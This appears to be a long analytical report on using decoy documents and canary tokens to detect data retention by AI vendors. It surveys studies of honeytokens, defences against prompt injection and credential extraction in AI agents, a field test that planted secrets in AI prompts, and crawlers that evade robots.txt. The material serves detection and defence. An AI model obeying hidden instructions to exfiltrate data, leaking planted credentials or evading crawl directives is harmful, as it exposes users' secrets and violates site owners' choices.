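An alert caused by the indexer can still be evidence, because the indexer can't fetch an address in February unless it has the contract's text then. The same is true of alerts caused by scanners. In its note on WildFire, Thinkst tells customers not to simply ignore the alert. If WildFire opened a contract that only the vendor had received, someone on the vendor's side must have had the file at the time. Dismissing every alert with a known scanner's name would discard some of the best evidence.

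Network addresses and software names can mislead in token alerts, as they can in access logs. An alert's arrival time can also mislead. Alerts from AWS keys arrive two to 30 minutes late because they pass through AWS's logs first, so the firm should compare the time when someone used the key, not the time of the notification. To learn which alerts its own systems trigger, the firm can keep similar tokens in a folder that no vendor can open for a few weeks before the agent starts work.

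### What decoys cost

A decoy contract looks real to everyone who doesn't know about it, including legitimate users and programs. An agent might send a renewal offer to the invented supplier. An employee could add the contract's value to next year's spending forecast, or a search for the firm's usual payment terms could return invented ones. Twenty decoys in a folder of 2,000 contracts (1 percent) are enough to distort an average if their prices are unusual.

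The firm can reduce this risk by giving the decoys ordinary prices and distant expiry dates, and by telling the person who prepares the forecast which entries to leave out. In the 12 real contracts, it should add only things that don't affect the terms, such as a reference address in an annex, and never alter a price or a delivery date. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina similarly note that small changes to real patients' records may be unacceptable, but adding a record for a patient who doesn't exist may be harmless because no one will ever treat that patient.

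Investigating alerts takes time, including the vendor's. The vendor's security software might treat a planted login key as a leaked password and start an investigation. If the agent tries the key because the contract appears to tell it to, the firm has arguably caused the behaviour it is complaining about. A key with no instruction next to it is fairer and gives clearer evidence.

The client should therefore settle in advance whether its contract with the vendor permits decoys. The vendor's terms, or those of the AI provider behind it, may restrict security testing or forbid customers from submitting false data. An agreement could allow the client to plant inert tokens, require the vendor to help explain an alert within a set number of days, and state that one alert justifies questions but not ending the contract. It should also cover the network addresses recorded in alerts, since these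 can be personal data under European law.

To ask for permission, the firm has to tell the vendor that there are decoys, though it need not say which files they are. This is fair to an honest vendor and may deter a dishonest one from selling the contracts. But it also gives a vendor that still wants to keep the contracts a reason never to open a link, write to a contact or try a key from the folder. If the warning makes such vendors more careful, the firm can conclude less from silence.

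## Controlled experiments with decoys, on people and on AI agents

The 2 percent chance that someone would use a token was invented. Researchers have measured real rates by putting decoys in front of people and AI agents and counting how many fell for them. In some tests every intruder did. But these intruders were looking for something to steal, or were agents following an attacker's instructions, unlike a vendor that reads the contracts with permission and then fails to delete them.

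### Intruders on baited computers

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes dishonest insiders who use someone else's account (masqueraders) from those who use their own (traitors). To test decoys on masqueraders, the researchers set up several machines with three invented users, filled the accounts with real personal files under changed names, and added decoys with names like "stolen passwords". Some decoys contained logins for Gmail and university accounts that the researchers monitored.

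They then posted the machines' addresses and passwords on web forums, in messages that looked like a novice's mistake. Twenty visitors arrived in the first week, and five of them set off an alarm, mostly by trying a login they had found in a decoy. The detection rate for thieves is probably higher than 25 percent, because an unknown number of the visitors were just curious. Nobody did legitimate work on the machines, so the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

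Visitors also tried at least twice to copy decoy files off the machines. The paper lists notable actions by six visitors but alarms from only five, so one visitor seems to have tried to copy files without setting off an alarm. The researchers knew about it because they recorded the commands typed on their own machines, but the firm has no such recording from its vendor's machines.

In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues sent documents designed to send a signal when opened to internet users who had agreed only to open them. Of the 22 documents opened in Microsoft or Adobe software, 21 sent a signal. None of the four opened in other programs, such as Google Docs, did.

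The researchers left traitors for future work because they had no good way to test them. Even an honest vendor's agent resembles a traitor more than a masquerader, because it uses credentials the firm issued to it.

### How many decoys to plant, and where

Ben Salem and Stolfo's *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) looked at the trade-off between catching intruders and bothering the computer's owner. Ben Salem's *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012) describes the two experiments in detail.

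For the first, 52 computer science students each planted between 10 and 40 decoys on their own computers and used them normally for about a week. They opened decoys by accident 41 times, less than once per person on average. Nine of these were in the Downloads folder, eight of them by the same student. Some others probably came from media players, which open files in the music folder to look for new songs.

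In the second experiment, 40 volunteers played thieves on a lab computer with more than 100,000 files. Software raised an alert whenever someone read, copied or zipped a decoy. All 40 triggered an alert within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute.

| Decoys planted | Accidental openings by 13 owners in about a week | Alerts from 10 thieves | Average time before a thief's first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
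| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

Ben Salem concluded that 20 decoys were the best compromise. They caught thieves about as quickly as 40 did, with a quarter as many accidental triggers.

Forty out of 40 is strong evidence despite the small sample. If each thief had a 10 percent chance of avoiding the decoys for ten minutes, the chance that all 40 would hit one is

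0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percent. So the detection rate for this kind of thief is very probably above 90 percent.

It could be lower for thieves with other habits. The two slowest to access a decoy had unusual strategies. One was mainly interested in the owner's online banking, and the other expected the valuable files to be in the administrator's account. Decoys in nine of the 40 locations never caught anyone. The most successful decoys were in folders on the desktop. Of the decoys thieves opened, they found 88 percent by browsing through folders and 12 percent with a search tool. An agent that reads files through an API doesn't see a desktop, so placing decoys in conspicuous folders may not help much with agents.

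Another experiment on people had a lower detection rate. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) cites work by Han and colleagues in which 56 percent of 150 contestants in a hacking competition triggered at least one trap. The same researchers put traps in a real web application for seven months and had no false alarms.

Ben Salem also compared thieves with people who had harmless reasons to use a colleague's computer. With 30 decoys on the machine, thieves touched about nine on average and the others almost none. This suggests that a person who touches many decoys has bad intentions. The same inference doesn't work for software, because an honest vendor's indexer would open every decoy in the contract folder.

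The results don't extend to insiders. A masquerader has no right to be in the system, so an unexplained read can be enough to expose one, as it was in the 2023 mail intrusion. According to the thesis, the evidence against insiders has to come from what they do with the information later.

### Fake tools for a hijacked agent

Most recent work on AI agents deals with prompt injection. In *AgentShield* (2026), Rassul and Rashid assume that the attacker can plant instructions in any data the agent reads, but can't change the user's task or the agent's code. Their system checks every tool call before it runs. It looks for three things:

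- calls to fake tools, such as one named "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server"
- any of five fake credentials in the data the agent sends
- values that aren't on an approved list, such as an unknown bank account or email domain

Suppose the firm ran its own agent, and a supplier wrote a contract with a hidden instruction to email every price to an outside address. If the agent obeyed, the system would raise an alarm because the address wouldn't be on the approved list.

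Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. They tested four models on AgentDojo, the benchmark from the FIDES tests. In the main test, with 512 runs per model, the system raised an alarm on 26 to 37 percent of attempts. The rate is low partly because the models often did not follow the hidden instructions, which left nothing to detect. Among attacks that succeeded, the system detected 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (91 percent) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. Too few attacks succeeded on the other two models to give a useful rate.

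The 100 percent figure for GPT-5-mini is hard to interpret because the paper also reports that no attack on this model succeeded in 512 runs without a defence. The two counts may define success differently, but the figure deserves less weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

Decoys also accounted for less of the detection than the paper's emphasis on deception suggests. On GPT-4o-mini, the approved list produced 120 alarms and the fake tools only 15. The fake credentials didn't help in the standard tests because the simulated agents never browsed the files that contained them, although they caught some attacks written to steal credentials.

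Rassul and Rashid compared their system, AgentShield, with three existing defences. One, spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. It made attacks less successful on one model and more successful on another, and it raises no alarms. The other two classify text as harmful or harmless. One wrongly flagged 97.5 percent of harmless Kurdish text, while the other found only about 1 percent of attacks in any language. AgentShield avoids this problem by checking what the agent does instead of what it reads.

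None of the 485 runs of ordinary tasks on GPT-4o-mini (97 tasks, five runs each) raised a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.79 percent. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight false alarms daily. If an attacker hijacked one task in 1,000, most of the firm's alarms could be false. The checks add less than 50 milliseconds per tool call and require no extra model calls.

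The system also did well when attackers knew about the traps. It caught all 43 successful attacks of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, 12 of 17 on Llama 3.3 and 22 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. The misses had two causes, both easy to fix. Llama sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, so they no longer matched exactly, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials in a password field that the system didn't check.

A more basic weakness is that an attacker can use an approved tool to send data to an approved recipient. The paper's example is an email to an existing contact. When the firm hires a vendor, it adds the vendor to the approved list, so sending the packaging contract to the vendor looks normal, and the checks don't cover what the vendor does afterwards.

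### Planted keys and slow leaks

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) considers an attacker who tries to make an agent reveal passwords or keys. The prototype adds fake keys to the text the model receives and scans the model's answers for them. The fakes imitate the letter and digit patterns of real keys, so an attacker can't easily filter them out.

The scanner also needs a threshold for how closely an answer must match a fake key. Chauhan and Revankar scored a separate collection of harmless answers and chose a threshold that about 99 percent of them stayed below. This limits false alarms as long as later harmless answers resemble those in the collection.

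Adding more fake keys makes it more likely that an attacker takes one. If an attacker picks one key at random,

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where k is the number of fake keys, m is the number of real ones and β is the chance that the scanner misses a leaked fake. With one real key, three fakes and a 1 percent miss rate, the chance of detection is 3/4 × 0.99, or about 74 percent. An attacker who can tell which key works will take that one, and the chance falls to zero.

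In practice, attackers may also ask for a key in code or in pieces. The prototype therefore has two further monitors. One looks at the model's activations, which are numbers the model computes internally as it reads, for signs that it is about to reveal a key. The other keeps a running total of how much secret information the conversation seems to have leaked. Here is how combinations of these monitors compared with ordinary filters on single-message attacks:

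| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Scan for fake keys alone | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Prototype without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

Fake keys raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but on their own they missed 70 percent of the attacks. The activation monitor made a large difference, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

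Scanning for fake keys worked less well on the slow leaks. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight attempts per conversation to extract a small part of a secret. Scanning caught 6 percent of these conversations. The running total caught 90 percent, after nine turns on average, with no false blocks.

The running total blocks an answer when the estimated leak reaches ten bits. The estimate for a single turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so reaching the limit takes at least three turns. In the conversations that escaped, most of the leaking happened early and then stopped. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary, which is fair for a test of 50 conversations that they wrote themselves.

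The prototype's threat model excludes a malicious model provider, tampering with the software that runs the agent, and keys sent through tool calls, which AgentShield checks. If the vendor's software quietly saves the packaging contract in a session transcript, the agent's answers don't change, so the prototype has nothing to detect.

### Marks that an AI service checks on arrival

The hidden marks that Raz and colleagues put in documents are meant to work after a file has left the owner's systems. They are intended to catch malware that sends stolen files to an AI model to find out which are valuable, and employees who upload confidential documents to an AI service. When the service's filter finds a mark, it blocks or flags the upload.

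Each mark contains a cryptographic code, so ordinary text is extremely unlikely to pass the check by accident, and the tests produced no false positives. Marking an existing document takes less than a millisecond. Raz and colleagues also built an imitation of ransomware that uses a language model to choose its targets. The filter stopped it while it was examining the files, before it encrypted any.

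The marks' main advantage over network monitoring, tokens that call home, and document watermarks is that they survive copying and pasting and don't need to contact a server. But only the decoys written from scratch held up well against deliberate removal, so the 12 real contracts would have weaker protection than an invented one.

The marks would also cause false alarms during the renewals, because the vendor's agent has to send the packaging contract to a model to do its job, and a participating AI service would flag an honest vendor on the first request. The firm could perhaps arrange for the service to accept marked contracts from the vendor's account until the renewals were finished. A later upload, or one from a different account, would then be informative. But a vendor that kept the contract on its own disk, or used a service without the filter, would still go undetected.

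### Attacking agents, and an honest one that took the bait

Other researchers use decoys against AI agents that break into computers. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) report a 100 percent success rate in protecting 11 machines designed for hacking contests, without assuming any inside knowledge of the attacking model. They also released a tool that inserts the defences automatically, so setting them up should take little effort. Their 15 techniques include planting tokens, hiding valuable files and trapping agents in loops, so the 100 percent rate doesn't measure how often tokens alone would expose an agent.

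Tracebit, which sells canaries and so has an interest in the result, ran its own test in July 2026. Its canaries raised alerts throughout 152 runs. The test was of attackers, so it provides little evidence about a vendor that has permission to read the files.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) is the most informative test of decoys against attacking agents because it includes a group with ordinary security and no decoys. The target was a simulated database with a debugging page that deliberately exposed a real access key. In early trials, an AI agent found the key and exported the records in six requests. It ignored the decoys, which were on other pages, because it already had what it needed.

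Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the agent would look and ran 60 sessions with a small model:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the system identified and blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft, and the planted key added no measurable protection. The planted key did make it possible to identify the attacker in 95 percent of sessions, but the task told the agent which pages to try, so the bait was directly in its path. For the firm, the equivalent of removing the real key is to give the vendor's agent 12 contracts instead of 2,000. Decoys in the full folder might reveal that the agent read more than it needed, but they wouldn't prevent it.

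In a separate test on Google Cloud, the system refused the attacker's request within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. Ghifiardi measured the final version only once, so the usual response time may differ.

In another test, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access. In a later test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the planted key but didn't use it. These are single runs with small models, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. They do show that defenders who use honeytokens can't rely on the old assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests.

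AgentShield had no false alarms, but its decoys were very different. An honest agent has no reason to call a tool whose name shows that it sends data to an attacker, but it may try a planted key that looks useful. Obvious decoys can still attract agents under attack. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, agents called fake tools 87 times even when told in the attack prompt that the tools were traps. However, AI models can recognise some decoys, according to *SoK* (2025) and *Say Shibboleth* (2026), so an agent that avoids the bait isn't necessarily honest.

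### Why nobody has measured quiet retention

In almost all of these experiments, the defender controls the environment where the intruder or agent acts. Ben Salem's software ran on the computer that the thieves searched, AgentShield sits between an agent and its tools, and Ghifiardi's gateway handled every request. Raz and colleagues' marks are an exception, but they work only if the AI service at the other end cooperates. None of the experiments measures how often an authorised vendor keeps a copy of the data, or how likely a decoy is to reveal that copy.

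The firm could still plant around 20 decoys in the contract folder to detect over-reading, though Ben Salem's 100 percent detection rate was for human thieves and may not apply to agents. If it ran its own agent, it could also add an approved list of recipients and a few fake tools. But if a vendor has set off no alarms, the firm can't use AgentShield's 91 percent to lower its 30 percent estimate that the vendor has kept the contract. The 91 percent is the chance of an alarm when an agent obeys an attacker, not when a vendor keeps a file.

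This chance is difficult to measure in a laboratory. Suppose researchers built 100 imitation vendors, told 50 of them to keep the contracts, and counted how many set off a token within a year. They would know which vendors had a copy, but they would also have to decide what those vendors did with it, such as whether an indexer followed the links or the contracts sat in a backup. The detection rate would be high if they programmed half of the indexers to follow links, and almost zero if they programmed none to.

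A test with real vendors would show realistic behaviour, but the researchers wouldn't know which vendors had kept a copy. They could count the copies that alerts confirmed, but they couldn't calculate what share of all copies the tokens had found. To estimate that share, they could recruit vendors who agreed to an independent inspection of their systems after the test. The inspectors could look for the contracts in search indexes, transcripts and backups, and the researchers could compare the findings with the alerts. These vendors would probably be more careful than average, so the test would probably underestimate how many vendors keep copies. The inspections could still show how often a token reveals an existing copy, provided that some of the vendors had kept one.

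## A field test: secrets planted in two million AI prompts

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos put unique secrets into nearly two million prompts, sent them to AI services and waited to see whether anyone used one. Moore is best known for creating Metasploit, a program for testing computers' defences. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that the team found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and companies that had ignored zero-retention settings.

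The team tested the companies that a vendor's agent relies on, not the vendors themselves. Some are hosts, which run models on their own machines, and others are routers and resellers, which pay another company to answer each request. The firm can therefore use the results to help judge what happens to the packaging contract after the vendor sends it to a model, but not to find out whether the vendor still has it in a search index.

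### One secret, one request, one provider

The prompts looked like ordinary requests. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each one carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a working AWS key for an empty account. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, also lists host names and links to private code repositories among the planted items.

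Moore's team put each secret in only one request and sent that request to only one provider, so an alert identified the prompt, the model, the time and the company that first received the prompt. It didn't identify which company lost the secret, because the first company might have passed the prompt on.

To locate a leak, the team sent requests that were identical apart from their secrets to the same model through different resellers. Suppose 1,000 requests went through each of three resellers, all using the same host. If someone later used secrets from the first reseller's requests but none from the other two, the first reseller is the likely source. If the host were leaking even 1 percent of the secrets it received in a way that led to their use, the chance of no alerts from the other 2,000 requests would be

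0.99^2000 ≈ 2 × 10^−9

or about two in a billion. (The figures are invented.) The comparison works only if all the requests go out over the same days, since a host that an intruder controlled for one weekend would leak only that weekend's prompts.

The team also mapped where requests went. A company that passes on a request may include the next company's error message in its own, so a failed request can reveal several links in the chain. When a prompt contains the address of a picture, the machine that fetches the picture reveals its network address. Under30CEO reports that the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes this way, hundreds of which included a system the team couldn't identify. Even a vendor that wanted to tell the firm where its contract had gone might not be able to find out.

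The alerts were concentrated on particular routes, which suggests that the thieves did not take the secrets from Dragos's own records. Thieves with those records would have had secrets from every provider, so the alerts should have been scattered across all the routes.

The prompts probably did not all go through OpenRouter, the routing service, although ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* states that they did. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, describes prompts sent to widely used AI services in general, and Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* lists OpenRouter as one of four intermediaries through which prompts reached a single Chinese company. The mistake may have arisen because OpenRouter reacted more publicly than the others.

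### Stolen keys from at least three hosts

Attackers used AWS keys from prompts that at least three hosts had handled. None of the three knew of a breach until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest breach began in mid-July, according to Cornelißen.

In the largest case, thieves took about 200 keys in the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Even 20,000 calls would average about 100 per key, so they almost certainly used software to make them.

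In their calls, the thieves looked for stored files, and for passwords in two AWS services where companies keep them. They tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock, which would have let them run the models at the account owner's expense. They also tried to create their own users in the accounts, which would have let them keep access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. By November their tools included ARTEX, an AI-driven program that finds and exploits security weaknesses and has been linked to several recent cyberattacks.

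This is much stronger evidence than a visit to a web address. Some security scanners test any login key they find, but they have no reason to create a new user in a stranger's account.

Dragos also concluded that the thieves had almost certainly copied real customers' requests, because the hosts processed those alongside the test prompts. This seems right, since a thief can't tell whether a prompt contains a key without reading it, and the simplest method is to copy everything and search it afterwards. If the packaging contract passed through one of these hosts while thieves were copying prompts, they probably copied it too, even though it contained no key.

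Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is 0.01 percent, which helps to explain why the team needed so many. A client that planted 50 keys and spread them over the same routes would have had only about a 0.5 percent chance of an alert:

1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.005

The 0.01 percent is not a leak rate for any particular host, because nearly all the prompts went to other hosts or were sent on other days. A client whose vendor used a compromised host throughout late October would have faced a far higher risk.

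### Copied before the model ran

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had refused to process. A host normally checks each request at a gateway, for example to confirm that the customer has paid and that the model is available, before passing it to the machines that run the model. A refused request never reaches those machines, so whoever stole the keys can't have found them in the model's memory or in a stored answer. UA.News reports that Moore therefore places the copying at the entry point to the host's infrastructure.

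The gateway might instead have written refused requests to an error log that the thief later read. The short delay before some keys were used suggests live copying, but someone who checked a log every hour would be almost as fast.

If the thieves read a log, the host had kept some data. But if they copied requests as they arrived, they could have taken every prompt even from a host that deleted each one right after answering it. The stolen keys therefore prove onward transfer, meaning that a party nobody chose received the text, but they don't prove that the three hosts broke a promise to delete it.

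### Resellers that logged prompts

Several resellers on a marketplace for AI computing could read and keep customers' prompts. Cybernews reports that they used the marketplace's standard logging features, so they didn't have to break into anything. Moore found the leak by comparing resellers. Secrets sent to a model through some of them were later used, while secrets sent to the same model by other routes were not.

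Moore concluded that these resellers had logged the prompts and passed data to the people who used the credentials. The comparison supports the claim about logging better than the claim about passing data on. It shows that the secrets leaked somewhere on the reseller's part of the route, but the alerts would be the same whether an owner sold the logs, an employee copied them or an intruder stole them.

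The resellers do have a motive. Some marketplaces give each request to the lowest bidder, according to Under30CEO. Dragos points out that prompts are often worth more than the computing power used to answer them, so a reseller could charge less than it pays the host and make up the loss by selling the data it reads. A vendor that chose the cheapest route for the firm's 12 renewals would save a few pence and might never find out if the reseller sold the firm's data.

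### Links opened from a Chinese laboratory's systems

The third finding was that machines on an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the secret links two to three days after the team had sent them. Dragos's post didn't name the Chinese AI developer involved, but The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later told Reuters it was MiniMax.

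This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud. When other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, nobody opened the links. The model was the same in both cases, so the cause must lie in MiniMax's systems, not in the model or the wording of the prompts.

From July through October, the links in more than half of the requests for MiniMax's models led to such visits. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two thirds.

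It looks odd that the private requests did worse. If 55 percent of all requests led to a visit, and 40 percent of them carried a privacy setting, then only about 47 percent of the ordinary ones did:

(0.55 − 0.40 × 0.67) / 0.60 ≈ 0.47

(The 55 and 40 percent are invented.) A privacy setting changes which companies a router may use, so it could have sent a larger share of the requests to MiniMax's own cloud. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that MiniMax took a special interest in private requests. But the setting gave no protection on these routes.

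MiniMax replied that its security system had collected and stored links from messages that arrived through other companies, and had automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence that conversations had reached third parties in the requests it examined.

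Much of this is believable, because security software routinely opens links, and a regular delay of two to three days looks more like the result of a scheduled job than of an employee's curiosity. The visits don't prove that a person read the prompts or that MiniMax kept them for long. A system could extract the links, discard the rest of the text and produce the same alerts.

Even by MiniMax's account, it kept part of the prompt. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines the term to mean that a provider won't store a customer's data "for any period of time", and a link that a machine opens two days later has been stored for two days. The link can also be the most sensitive part of a prompt, since anyone with a private link to a shared folder may be able to open the folder. Because MiniMax says it opened only some of the links it stored, the share of requests from which it kept something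 could be well above half.

The scanning doesn't obviously explain everything else the team found:

- One link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat program made by ByteDance, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* gives a gap of 24 days in what seems to be the same case.
- After the link visits appeared to stop on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories that the team had mentioned in requests to MiniMax. It is unclear who, or whether they got any code.
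- The team also detected unusual activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but couldn't establish that anyone in Russia had opened them.

The Feishu link is the best evidence of the three that people saw part of a prompt, but it doesn't necessarily mean that an employee was reading customers' conversations. Some security systems post suspicious links to a chat channel for staff to review, and anyone who clicked on one there would leave the same trace. Even if that happened here, a link from a single request was still circulating more than three weeks later. MiniMax's public statement didn't mention the Feishu case or the attempted downloads.

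### Why the privacy setting stopped at the first company

When a customer turns on OpenRouter's zero-retention setting, the router sends requests only to endpoints with a zero-retention policy. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. A page that OpenRouter published before the incident lists retention policies as they appear in each provider's terms. The setting therefore selects providers that have promised not to store prompts, but it doesn't stop them from storing a prompt or forwarding it to a company that has made no such promise.

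Cybernews quotes Moore's summary that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". For example, Atlas Cloud, a US company that sells access to MiniMax's models, chose MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data from being processed in China. Its own systems may have worked as promised, but it forwarded the prompts to MiniMax, where its customers' settings had no effect on the link collection.

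The firm is one step further from the host. Its contract with the vendor might promise zero retention, the vendor's account with the router might have the setting turned on, and the router might choose only hosts that make the same promise. If the chosen host then forwards the packaging contract to a fourth company, the vendor, the router and the host could all believe they had kept their promises.

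### What the providers disclosed

Three hosts published their own explanations, which ENTER.CO summarises. The table compares these explanations with Moore's alerts, but none of the matches in the last column is certain.

| Company | Cause it gave | Models | Dates | How it fits the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a login credential for a repository on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 | Prompts from June and July | Could be the breach that began in mid-July |
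| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests from OpenRouter and took credentials from its virtual machines | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | Could be the theft of about 200 keys in late October |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November | Would explain link visits after requests that should have stayed with Novita |

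These disclosures are valuable because each company could inspect its own systems, which Moore could not do. The alerts proved that copies existed, and the companies' investigations identified the causes, which the tokens could not have revealed.

Together AI's notice is also the clearest evidence of storage in this case, since an outsider could download the prompts only if the host had kept them. Customers may have agreed to this retention, depending on the terms each had accepted. The download doesn't easily explain the keys that thieves tried within hours, or the keys in refused requests. Phala's compromised server explains both better.

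A mistake at Novita, not an intruder, sent some of its customers' prompts to MiniMax over five and a half months. An honest company can pass prompts on without knowing it, and its promise to delete them would still have been true of its own machines.

Moore's post describes three compromised hosts, but only two of the notices describe an intruder. If both match Moore's cases, at least one other host that lost keys to attackers is missing from the table. Atlas Cloud didn't report an intruder. It accepted MiniMax's explanation, which it said was consistent with its own finding that the visits began after it had forwarded the prompts. It has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax, and it told customers who had used M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

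### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and taken zero-retention status away from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It also said it had notified every customer who might be affected and had found no breach of its own systems.

ENTER.CO, citing BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement, names the three providers OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, and it doesn't connect the three companies' notices with the removals. The names are probably right, because the number matches, the companies published their notices at about the same time, and Atlas Cloud, the other host involved, withdrew its models voluntarily. But it is safer to say that these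 three companies disclosed incidents than that OpenRouter expelled them.

OpenRouter is also adopting Dragos's method permanently. It will plant secrets to check whether providers forward or leak requests, and an endpoint will have to pass validation before it regains the zero-retention label. This is better than reading the provider's terms. It would probably have exposed Novita's routing error within days, because MiniMax's machines would have visited links sent to Novita.

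A dishonest provider could still pass this test by storing every prompt but never opening a link or using a key, or by learning to recognise OpenRouter's test prompts and handling only those properly.

The notices went to OpenRouter's customers, which could include the renewal vendor but not the firm. A client can ask its vendor whether it received such a notice, which hosts handled the client's requests, and on which dates.

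### Keys attract thieves, and contracts may not

Two earlier cases suggest that attackers who find a key will use it. On 25 June 2024 Permiso, a security company, deliberately leaked an AWS key in a file on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers began trying to use the account within minutes. About 40 days later they ran more than 75,000 prompts through it in two days, mostly for sexual role-play with invented characters. In 2025 the intruder at Grafana Labs revealed themselves by testing a planted key.

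In all of these cases, including Moore's, the stolen item was useful to anyone who had it. A thief can test an AWS key in a second and sell it, or use it to run a chatbot at someone else's expense. The packaging supplier's unit prices are useful only to a few rivals and customers, and a thief who found them among 200 AWS keys might not notice them. A rival that bought the prices could read them without opening a link or trying a login. Moore's results therefore show how well keys and links expose copied prompts, but the theft of a contract without a planted key or link would have raised no alarm.

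The firm could take advantage of this by putting a decoy key in an annex to the packaging contract for a thief to try. But some AI services can remove known types of credential from prompts, and Moore recommends turning this filter on. That is good advice for real keys, but the filter would also remove the decoy and let the prices through, so the firm would get no alert if someone stole the prompt. The firm should also plant a link or an invented delivery contact, which a credential filter would normally leave in place.

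Leaks can also take months to show up. Thieves tried some of Moore's keys within hours, but Permiso's key saw little use for more than a month, and Cybernews reports that some links in the Dragos test received visits months after a single request. The results came out only a couple of weeks after the team sent its early November secrets, so the final count of leaks may be higher.

For the same reason, the test doesn't clear the providers that produced no alerts. Suppose a host received 1,000 keys and nobody used any of them. Statistics can put a limit on the share of keys that someone steals and then uses:

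1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true share were above 0.3 percent, the chance of getting no alerts would have been less than 5 percent. This assumes that keys leak independently, which would not be true in a two-day break-in like the one at Phala's server. The calculation also does not cover keys that someone copies but never uses, such as keys stored in a backup.

Moore advises companies to run models on their own machines if they can, and otherwise to buy directly from a large provider and avoid a router's default pool. Both options leave fewer places where a stranger could copy a prompt. The firm's vendor chooses the route, so the renewal contract would have to name the model providers the agent may use and rule out resellers. The firm would then have far fewer companies to question if a token in one of its contracts raised an alert.

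## Looking for planted text in the answers of AI systems

The secrets in Moore's field test exposed copies only when someone opened a link or tried a key. Plain text can't trigger an alert that way, but it can appear in an AI system's answers. The owner plants wording that exists nowhere else and later asks the system about it. If the answer contains that wording, the system has obtained the text. It may have fetched the text just before answering, found it in a stored index or learned it in training, and only the last two involve a lasting copy.

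### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

In 2025 some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity was reading web pages they had closed to it. Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes a summary with links. The customers had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, and had also blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly declares.

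*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains and got detailed answers about their content.

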